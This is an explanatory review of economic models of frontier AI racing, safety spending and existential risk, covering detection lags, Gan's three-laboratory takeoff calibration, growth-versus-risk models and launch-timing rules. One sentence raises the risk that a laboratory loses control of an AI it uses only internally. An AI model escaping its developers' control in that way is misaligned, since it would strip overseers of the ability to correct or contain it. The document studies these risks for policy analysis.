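Laboratories usually have more capable models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it, and the rival can't see the model until it is deployed. Both firms promise to pace, and each will start racing if it discovers that the other has cheated. A cheater gains a lead of 0.5L before its rival reacts, and then keeps it.

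With the numbers above, cheating is worth

1/λ − [1/λ − 1/(0.1 + λ)]e^(−λL).

With no lag, this is the value of open racing. As the lag grows, it approaches 1/λ, the value of racing against a rival that never reacts. Pacing is worth 5, so it can last only if cheating is worth no more than 5:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value if both race openly | Value of cheating if the rival never reacts | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
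|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 20 | Pacing can't last |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 years |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 3.1 years |
| 0.18 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 years |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.15, a firm would prefer pacing to open racing but would most like to race in secret. The threat of a race deters it only if its rival will find out soon enough. At 0.20 or more, even undetected racing is worth no more than pacing, so the firms don't need to see each other's work. The detection lags are long because the example runs in years. If everything happened ten times as fast, the longest lag that would still deter secret racing at 0.15 would be less than four months.

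Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators with inside access, such as METR, which tests AI models, could shorten the lag. More information makes restraint easier in their model because firms can punish cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which has no such punishment, more information encourages teams to cut safety. Transparency doesn't guarantee pacing, however, because two level firms may both race whatever the lag.

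They also assume that hidden AI models cause no danger before release. This leaves out a serious risk if a laboratory could lose control of an AI it uses only for its own research.

### Three laboratories in an 18-month takeoff

In the November 2026 preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how much faster laboratories would go when competing than under a common rule. Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of the output himself.

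His starting point is a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It covers the period, often called a takeoff, between two milestones. At the first, AI fully automates coding, and at the second, AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project gives its figures "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan added the remaining assumptions:

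| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures example |
| Probability if government caps the risk | 40% | AI Futures example |
| Number of laboratories | 3 | AI Futures example |
| Compute for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Gan's assumption |
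| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of four times as much research compute | Doubles research speed | Gan's assumption |
| Research speed at the end compared with the start, for the same compute | 10 times | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the hazard that is state risk (the rest is step risk) | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the hazard in the second half of the capability range | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
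| Share of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Prize for the winner, as a share of the industry's final value | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | Gan's assumption |

He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. With this setting, a year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the hazard at every later level of capability. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a system of risk assessments, not for a pause of this kind.

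In the model, each of three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research throughout the takeoff. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for the prize. Each month by which a laboratory finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^0.075, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5.

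Each laboratory has a stronger incentive to speed up alone than all three have to speed up together. If all three finish a month sooner, nobody's odds of winning the prize change, and each gains only 0.25 percent from waiting less for its payoff. This is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.0025 to the cumulative hazard. If one laboratory alone finishes a month sooner, it gains the same 0.25 percent plus about 2.5 percent from better odds of winning. The hazard rises by only a third as much, because the other two haven't changed speed. A laboratory therefore speeds up unless all three going faster would add at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083, to the cumulative hazard per month saved.

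Of that 8.3 percent, 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize and 0.25 from discounting. The remaining 0.5 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, which arises because each laboratory ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

His formula for the length of the takeoff, T, is simple to use. With a research share of x percent,

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83√(50/x)) months.

A share of 50 percent gives 18 months and a share of 7.7 percent gives 30. The main results are:

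| Arrangement | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
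| A common rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The race's 18-month length is an input to Gan's model. He set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put 50 percent of their compute into research, and he took the corresponding date from the AI Futures Project. The model shows what would make laboratories race that fast, but it isn't independent evidence that they would.

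The 69-month figure doesn't depend on the strength of the contest, but it does depend on the growth of compute, because a share of 0.06 percent can finish the work only if total compute grows about 2,900-fold in the meantime. This pace is best for the laboratories alone, since Gan leaves out both the customers' gains from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

The last row of the table is probably closer to what the United States could achieve alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

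### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and removing the contest then contributes only 39 percent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest contributes 65 percent.

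The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard, which triples the effect of every private reward for speed, including the reward from the contest. With either force alone, laboratories would devote less than 4 percent of their compute to capability research.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second. Its average share is 44 percent, so the hazard externality is the larger cause. Gan's conclusion that the contest matters most therefore holds only if the danger is high.

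Better safety research helps less when laboratories are racing than it would if their speed were fixed. If safety research were 25 percent more productive, the probability of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, leaving the probability at 66 percent. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 lowers the probability only to 54 percent, again partly because the laboratories race harder. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed, to reduce the danger without slowing the race.

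One laboratory's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to a research share of 0.06 percent, the others slow from 50 to 35 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what a rule binding all three would achieve. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a laboratory's value, rivals would instead respond to a little restraint by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' advice to commit to caution therefore depends partly on how the rewards are structured.

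### What if laboratories published everything?

Gan also finds that open source would slow the race to the coordinated pace if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. All three laboratories would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. If one laboratory increased its research, it would bring the shared finish forward by only a third as much as if all three made the same increase, and it would add a third as much hazard. Because the gain and the hazard would shrink in the same proportion, each laboratory would face the same trade-off as under a common rule.

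Real publication would fall short of this in several ways. A delay before release would give the publisher a temporary head start, and any research kept private would restore some of the competition. Foreign laboratories, which Gan's model leaves out, could also use the findings. For similar reasons, the AI Futures Project thinks it would be less desirable for the United States to publish all its AI research alone than under an international agreement, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

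The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to reserve some compute for safety research and publish nearly all the results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so regulators would have less need to judge which projects count as safety research.

### Where the calibration fails

For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, a 50 percent research share is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest. The same probability of catastrophe is spread over fewer months, so each extra month at a dangerous level of capability adds more risk, while the safety knowledge gained in that month is worth about the same. With a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by almost stopping or by racing as hard as it could. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts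 for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so for part of that range the model has no equilibrium at 50 percent.

If the contest stays at its original strength, a nine-month takeoff has a racing equilibrium in which the laboratories put 95 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in seven months, with a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality would then be enough to push the laboratories past the assumed speed, even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the figure for his model should be higher because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

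The argument also assumes that time makes AI safer. If the year's pause cut the probability only to 50 percent instead of 40, the fit would fail. If safety research produced nothing, slower development would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories.

### What the competitors choose

| Model | What competitors choose | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
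| Armstrong and colleagues | Precautions, once | Capabilities |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety, once | Total resources |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at every moment | The pace of safety progress |
| Gan | One share of compute for capability research | Safety's share of compute and the growth of compute |

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivalry is dangerous because it takes effort away from safety, so protecting safety budgets would address the danger directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's, safety work continues at its own pace and the danger comes from giving it too little time, so limits on speed matter more. Real laboratories can neglect safety and hurry at the same time, but none of the four models lets competitors adjust both safety effort and speed during a race.

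Gan's model doesn't address when in a takeoff to slow down, because each laboratory keeps the same research share throughout. The AI Futures Project argues that a constant share adds most of the extra time at low levels of capability, where that time is least valuable. It prefers slowing down more towards the end, when haste is more dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with the safety work.

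## How much safety should a growing economy buy, and can faster growth lower risk?

Laboratories in a race weigh only their own gains and losses. In growth models, a planner chooses for a whole society, which can give up some consumption now for a better chance of survival. How much it should give up depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

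Economists usually describe that loss of value with γ (gamma), the curvature of utility. An extra dollar of consumption adds satisfaction in proportion to c^(−γ), where c is how much the person already consumes. When γ is 1, satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody who consumes twice as much. When γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. A 1 percent rise in consumption therefore adds the same satisfaction at every level of consumption when γ is 1, but half as much each time consumption doubles when γ is 2.

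Being alive doesn't lose its value in this way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the value of a year of life today at about four times a year's consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, yearly satisfaction of 4 + log c (for γ = 1) and of 5 − 1/c (for γ = 2) both match that figure.

Suppose a society faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction this year and no danger afterwards. It discounts the future at 2 percent a year and expects constant consumption, so its future is worth 50 times one year's satisfaction. To remove the danger, it should be willing to give up at most these shares of this year's consumption:

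| Consumption compared with today | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 times | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 10 times | 3.1% | 20% |
| 100 times | 4.2% | 71% |

If two societies, one with log utility and one with a γ of 2, start out willing to pay the same share for safety, a hundredfold rise in wealth roughly doubles that share in the first and multiplies it by 36 in the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of γ and describe estimates of up to 2 as standard.

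The economist Charles Jones built this effect into a 2016 growth model in which inventors can work on ordinary goods or on goods that save lives. As Aschenbrenner recounts, Jones found that a society may come to value safety so much that it lets consumption grow more slowly than it could. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) judges that growth models with this shift towards safety seem consistent with the data. But in Jones's life-saving model, people reduce individual deaths by buying more life-saving goods. Extinction is different because the growth that makes people richer may also cause it.

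### How much danger is growth worth?

Jones's 2016 paper also has a model called "Russian roulette", in which each new technology might kill everyone. His 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, applies a similar model to artificial intelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the two as essentially equivalent. In both, each percentage increase in technology carries the same step risk, so the planner's main decision is when to stop advancing technology permanently.

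The rule for stopping is easy to work out with illustrative numbers. Suppose each 1 percent rise in consumption brings a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, and the whole advance happens quickly enough to ignore discounting. Another 1 percent is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. That value starts at 4 and rises with wealth, and the planner should stop when it reaches 10:

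| γ | Consumption at the stopping point, compared with today | Total chance of extinction accepted | Highest chance worth accepting for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 403 times | 45% | Any chance short of certainty |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 7.6% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 4.1% | 11% |

When γ is 2, yearly satisfaction is 4 today and can never exceed 5. Even unlimited consumption would make life only 25 percent better, so it can't justify a chance of extinction above 20 percent. This limit explains why *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, concludes from Jones's 2024 paper that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pursuing AI for economic gain, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the danger.

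Log utility has no such ceiling, which can lead to odd advice. If each 1 percent of growth were only half as dangerous, the planner with log utility would continue until the total chance of extinction reached 55 percent instead of 45. With γ at 2, the same change would lower the total from 7.6 to 6.9 percent. With γ at 0.5, the planner in this example never stops, so extinction is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that in the Russian roulette model, society can avoid catastrophe under the best policy only if γ is at least 1.

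Jones found an exception for AI that lengthens lives, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A person who cares only about their own remaining years, and doesn't discount them, would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death to double them, whatever the value of γ. The argument is weaker for a planner who also counts people not yet born, because extinction would prevent their lives and longer lives for people alive today wouldn't compensate them.

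### How much should society spend against the danger?

Besides stopping, a planner can reduce risk by spending on safety. Jones's 2025 paper, which Gan cites alongside the 2024 one, covers how much to spend against AI's existential risk. The planner should spend until the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the value of the added safety.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, the hazard is proportional to the square of the share of income that society consumes, so giving up half of consumption cuts the hazard to a quarter. If a single year carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, with no danger afterwards and again a 2 percent discount rate, a planner with log utility should give up 50 percent of that year's consumption, which lowers the chance to 0.25 percent. When γ is 2, the planner should give up only 37 percent, because each further cut in consumption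 lowers utility by more. If the society were ten times richer, the planner should give up 60 percent with log utility and 73 percent when γ is 2.

These shares are very large because a 1 percent chance of losing everything is a large loss. But if the chance of extinction were below 0.25 percent, the same calculation would justify no spending. Under this formula, giving up the first 1 percent of consumption removes only about 2 percent of the danger, which isn't worth the cost when the danger is small. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own model, the hazard rises only while society makes no sacrifices for safety, a feature they call potentially unappealing. If the first safety measures were extremely effective for their cost, society would start buying some while the hazard was still rising. How much to spend against a small risk therefore depends on whether cheap, effective measures exist.

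Growiec and Prettner (2025) also study existential risk and growth under advanced AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their April 2026 revision, they conclude that even low-probability catastrophes justify substantial investment in AI safety, and that current efforts fall short. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about 100 million dollars specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates the true sacrifice because it leaves out work against smaller disasters that also lowers existential risk, as well as consumption that people forgo because of regulation.

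### Moving scientists into safety

Safety may also require new knowledge, which spending can't produce at once. Aschenbrenner's version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he drafted in 2019 and published as a working paper in 2020, therefore divides the economy into two sectors. One produces consumption goods and the other produces safety, such as pollution control or protective equipment for laboratories. Each sector has workers, who make its goods, and scientists, who find better ways to make them. The hazard rate of extinction is

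δ = constant × C^ε / H^β,

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output, ε measures how strongly consumption adds to the danger and β how strongly safety reduces it. Totals matter here, not amounts per person, since climate change, for example, depends on the world's total emissions.

Suppose a fixed share of people works on safety and both sectors grow at 3 percent a year. The hazard then changes by (ε − β) times 3 percent a year. If ε is 1 and β is 1.5, it falls by 1.5 percent a year. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard over the whole future is only 0.067, so the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is about 6 percent. If the two exponents are equal, the hazard stays constant and a catastrophe eventually happens. If ε exceeds β by 0.5, the hazard doubles about every 46 years.

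A planner can do better by moving people between sectors. Let k be the hazard rate times the value of society's future, measured in years of current consumption. Aschenbrenner shows that the best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is

βk / (1 − εk).

With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a future worth 200 years of consumption, k is 0.2. If β is 1 and ε is 1.2, the planner should put 21 percent of workers into safety. At the same hazard, the share rises to 43 percent if the value of the future doubles and 68 percent if it triples. The value of the future rises with wealth because extra consumption matters less as people get richer. This happens at any discount rate, so even an impatient society puts more of its workers into safety as it grows.

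The ratio of safety scientists to consumption scientists follows the same formula, adjusted for how quickly ideas in each sector multiply and gain value. When ε is no larger than β and γ is high enough, the consumption sector's shares of workers and scientists both shrink towards zero. Consumption per person still grows, but more slowly than it could. If ε and β are both 1, γ is 2 and safety output per person grows at 2 percent a year, then in the long run consumption per person grows at 1 percent a year and the hazard falls by 1 percent a year. If γ is 1.5 instead, consumption per person grows at 1.33 percent a year and the hazard falls by 0.67 percent a year.

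When ε is moderately larger than β, the hazard can first rise and then fall. A poor society employs nearly everyone in producing consumption goods, so the danger grows with the economy. Once the society is rich enough, workers move into safety work fast enough to more than offset the danger that growth adds. Economists call the same pattern in pollution an environmental Kuznets curve. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner supports this idea by observing that people now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago.

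If ε is far larger than β, even moving nearly everybody into safety may not be enough to stop the hazard from rising. Suppose population grows at 1 percent a year and safety output per person can grow at 2 percent at most, so total safety output grows at 3 percent. If consumption per person stays constant, total consumption grows at 1 percent. The hazard then changes by ε × 1 percent − β × 3 percent a year, so it rises if ε is more than three times β. If research has sharply diminishing returns and safety output per person can grow at only 0.5 percent a year, the limit falls to 1.5 times β. Above that limit, society can avoid catastrophe only if consumption per person keeps falling.

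### The rise and fall of danger in numbers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2024 version replaces the two sectors with a single choice. Technology A determines how much society could consume, and the planner chooses the share x that it actually consumes. The rest pays for safety, either directly or through bans on profitable but risky activities. The hazard is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β.

More advanced technology is more dangerous unless society gives something up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, because otherwise society could lower the hazard only by letting consumption shrink.

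In their main simulation, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5, and both technology growth and the discount rate are 2 percent a year. The simulation begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The planner at first makes no sacrifices for safety, and the hazard rises with technology to 0.1 percent a year today and just under 0.2 percent around 2049. The planner then starts making sacrifices for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent.

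This figure is an illustration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to match a hazard of 0.1 percent today, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and to put the peak about 25 years from now. The result depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Long-run growth of consumption per year | Long-run fall in the hazard per year | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
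| 1 (log utility) | 1.0% | Slows towards zero | Zero |
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | Positive |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.67% | Positive |

The planner weighs the satisfaction from a 1 percent rise in consumption against the extra hazard times the value of civilization. When γ is 2, that satisfaction halves each time consumption doubles, while the value of civilization approaches a ceiling, so the hazard the planner will accept also halves. Under log utility, the satisfaction stays the same, and the acceptable hazard falls only because civilization slowly becomes more valuable.

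With log utility and these inputs, the hazard after t years is about 1/t, or 0.1 percent a year after 1,000 years and 0.01 percent after 10,000. This decline is too slow to make long-term survival likely. The chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000 is only about 1 in 10, and so is the chance of then surviving to year 100,000.

### Why faster progress can lower the danger

Suppose first that there is no safety policy and the only danger is state risk. Society passes through three stages on its way to permanent safety and spends 20 years in each, with hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.10, which means a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If progress is twice as fast, society spends 10 years in each stage, and the chance falls to 4.9 percent.

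Faster progress brings the most dangerous stage forward, so the hazard rises sooner, but the cumulative hazard is still lower because each stage is shorter. If society instead stops at the first stage for good, its cumulative hazard reaches 0.10 after a century and keeps growing. A temporary boom, in which society uses second-stage technology for five years of the first stage and then falls back, adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard without shortening any stage.

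In this simple model, faster progress either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged. It makes no difference if technology never leads to a safe stage, because catastrophe is then inevitable at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's full model includes safety policy, which strengthens the case for speed because faster growth makes society rich enough to buy safety sooner, and the prospect of a better future makes safety worth more today.

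Faster technological progress may improve the odds of survival only slightly. In the main example, a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Halving the hazard over the next ten years, with no jump, would raise that chance by about half as much. Very slow growth is much worse. If exponential growth gave way to growth in proportion to a fixed power of time, society could survive in the long run only if that power were above 5. A one-off rise in technology has about the same effect on safety spending as an equal proportional cut in the discount rate.

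All this assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with time, regardless of how technology changes. The hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. If technology stays constant at 1, the cumulative hazard over all time is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, the chance falls to 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the chance falls to zero.

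For AI, this assumption matters more than the exact value of γ. Speeding up AI capability research alone is not a balanced acceleration, because many safeguards, such as new laws and institutions, won't arrive any sooner. Faster, please! uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk, but their result doesn't establish that because it concerns overall technological progress, not AI alone. They say that holding back particular dangerous technologies while supporting protective ones may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research.

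### What if the danger comes from taking steps?

With step risk, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't make them safer. Ten experiments with a 1 percent chance of disaster each carry a total risk of 9.6 percent, whether researchers do them in one year or in ten. Society can lower the total only by making the experiments safer or skipping some. Stopping research for good skips all the remaining experiments, so it is the safest path if existing technology is harmless.

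The danger of an experiment may also depend on how many others are happening at the same time. If doubling the speed of research more than doubles the yearly hazard, the hazard is convex in speed and haste adds to the total. Suppose existing technology brings a state risk of 0.1 percent a year. Research adds a step risk of 0.025 percent a year when technology grows at 2 percent, and this quadruples each time the speed doubles. Until technology has doubled, the cumulative hazards are:

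| Growth of technology per year | Years to double | From state risk | From step risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 7.1% |
| 2% | 35 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 4.2% |
| 4% | 17 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 3.4% |
| 8% | 9 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 4.2% |
| 16% | 4 | 0.004 | 0.069 | 7.1% |

The safest speed here is 4 percent, twice the current one. If step risk doubled when speed doubled, its total would be the same at every speed, and going as fast as possible would be safest because it would reduce state risk. If state risk were a hundred times lower, the safest speed in the convex case would be 0.4 percent.

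The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper centers on this trade-off. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, convexity can make the safest growth rate finite, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The paper's abstract says that the safest rate may easily be high, and that below it, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers total risk. Whether AI development is now above or below that rate depends on how much danger existing technology poses and how sharply faster development adds to it. There is no reliable estimate of either.

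Safety policy can make speed less dangerous. In the 2024 version, once society is already spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk unless the hazard rises faster than a certain power of speed. With β at 2, the exponent is 5 when γ is 1.5 and 3 when γ is 2. This is because one safety effort can cover many simultaneous experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against every biological laboratory at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates this advantage of working fast.

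Gan notes that a pause in AI development likewise stops step risk but not state risk. If a takeoff lasts only months, the safety research made possible by a delay may outweigh the added state risk.

### Is the danger temporary?

The case for growth depends on risk eventually falling. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) examines the view that humanity faces high risk for a few centuries and very low risk afterwards. The view matters because many people who work on existential risk believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has enormous value, and he argues that these beliefs are in tension.

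If the risk is 20 percent in every century forever, humanity can expect only four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is then worth a tenth of a century, because the same danger returns in the next one. If the danger instead lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. The cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and 0.4 if it lasts twenty.

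Thorstad calls the Kuznets curve probably the best argument that the danger is temporary, but he doubts the argument. Aschenbrenner's equation makes consumption the source of danger, which fits climate change better than engineered diseases or AI, where the danger comes from technology. Technology also improves both sectors in the model, so results about consumption may not apply to risks from technology. Some safety research is also dangerous, since a method of deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

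Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the criticism applies to the earlier draft and that their current model withstands it. The newer hazard formula includes technology directly, and the hazard rises with technology if society keeps consuming the same share of what it could. But if the amount consumed stays constant, the hazard falls as technology advances, because all the extra capacity goes into safety. Extra safety effort always lowers the hazard in this formula, so the formula doesn't address the asteroid example.

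The newer model also only partly supports the hope that the dangerous period will be short. In the main simulation, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. With γ at 2, it still takes about a century. Even if the danger is temporary in this sense, it could last many centuries.

Another objection is that Aschenbrenner's hazard equation holds ε and β constant for all time. People could switch to safer goods, which would lower ε, or a mature safety technology could raise β. The order in which particular inventions arrive may matter more than either number. An estimate from today's economy could therefore wrongly suggest that catastrophe is inevitable or that safety is assured. The newer paper avoids part of this problem because its basic argument about exposure works for any relationship between technology and the hazard, and an appendix extends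 the policy results beyond the specific formula. But it still requires all the sources of risk and safety to speed up together.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, pointed out that stopping growth might be better if risk is low today but would peak at a high level as growth continues. Suppose today's hazard is 0.01 percent a year and passing the peak would add 0.5 to the cumulative hazard, a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. Stagnation would take 5,000 years to add as much. Somebody who cares mainly about the next thousand years would therefore prefer permanent stagnation, even though Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that it is eventually fatal. A temporary delay is easier to justify. Waiting 50 years would add only 0.005 to the cumulative hazard, so it would lower total risk if people used the time to make the peak more than 1 percent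 less dangerous.

### Nobody plans for the whole world

The planner in these models chooses the best level of safety for everyone, but real governments and companies each make their own choices. Thorstad notes that safety from extinction is a global public good. Every country benefits whoever pays, so each prefers to let others pay. Short election cycles and common errors of judgement also lead governments to spend too little on the distant future.

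Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, makes a stronger objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another forum discussion. He argues that the world could have both high consumption and very low existential risk if countries coordinated well, but that without coordination, fear of falling behind or being conquered can push them to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. For example, a single planner for the whole world would never build nuclear weapons for use in war, yet several rich countries keep them.

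A defender of the growth models could answer that short-sightedness matters more than national selfishness. If a country with a tenth of the world's people cared equally about everyone alive, it would be willing to pay at most about ten times as much for safety. Caring equally about all future generations could raise its willingness to pay far more. But concern for the distant future also makes control over that future more valuable, which raises the prize for winning a race.

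Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional cost-benefit standards. They maintain that growth still helps if governments eventually respond to greater wealth by demanding more safety, so slowing progress lowers risk only if policy fails badly and for a long time. They also say their results are not a case against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

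## When is it worth waiting before releasing a dangerous technology?

A planner who has a dangerous technology ready to use must decide when to release it. Waiting may make the release safer, but people go without the benefits in the meantime. Economists first studied this decision for ordinary innovations, where delay can be worthwhile even though it brings no extra safety.

### Launching an ordinary innovation

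*Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) sets out the standard problem. An innovator pays a one-time cost I and then receives a benefit every year. The benefit grows at a rate g whether or not the innovation is in use, perhaps because the market is expanding, and the discount rate r is higher than g. Waiting another year saves a year's interest on the cost, rI, but gives up that year's benefit. A single owner should therefore launch when the yearly benefit reaches rI.

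Suppose an innovation costs 100 to launch, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the benefit would be 1 a year now and grows at 3 percent a year. At launch, all future benefits are worth 1/(0.05 − 0.03), or 50, times the yearly benefit at that time. Launching today would therefore lose 50. Launching would break even after about 23 years, when the yearly benefit reaches 2, but the owner should wait until year 54, when it reaches 5. Launching then brings a profit of 150, which is worth 10.3 in today's money.

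If the first firm to launch takes the whole market, competitors can't wait until year 54. If one planned to, a rival would launch in year 53, and so on back to year 23, when the yearly benefit is (r − g)I and launching earns no profit. Competition therefore brings the launch forward by about 30 years and eliminates the entire profit of 10.3.

Rivalry can also have the opposite effect. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 1999), two firms can each pay to start a research project that succeeds at a random date, so the first to start may not win. The value of the prize also changes unpredictably. A firm can't get its money back if that value falls, so it should wait until the prize is well above the break-even level. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping this choice open.

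Suppose starting costs 100, each project succeeds at a hazard of 20 percent a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A lone firm breaks even when the prize is worth 125. If the prize has no upward or downward trend, Weeds's model gives these starting points:

| Yearly volatility of the prize | Lone firm starts when the prize reaches | Two rivals start when the prize reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 233 | 131 for one, 298 for the other |
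| 50% | 533 | 960 for both |

At the lower volatility, fear of losing the prize makes one firm start almost as soon as it can break even. At the higher volatility, a firm that started early would soon bring its rival into the race, and both would lose the benefit of waiting, so both can hold back. They can wait even longer than a lone firm would, because each must pay the full cost for only an even chance of coming first. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away and the sprint begins. Waiting this long is the best of several equilibria for the two firms, and in others they start sooner.

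### How much launch risk is worth accepting?

With a dangerous technology, waiting can also raise the chance that the launch goes well. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a minimal model of this kind that Binder published in 2021. In the model, launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, carries a step risk of catastrophe. A successful launch protects humanity from other threats, which until then are a state risk with a constant hazard m.

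Suppose safety research makes the launch risk p fall at a rate k, so that p = p₀e^(−kT) after T years. Humanity must survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, so the chance of a good outcome is

e^(−mT)(1 − p).

Waiting a little longer loses m(1 − p), the background hazard times the chance that the launch would have gone well. It gains kp, the fall in launch risk. The two are equal when

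p = m/(m + k).

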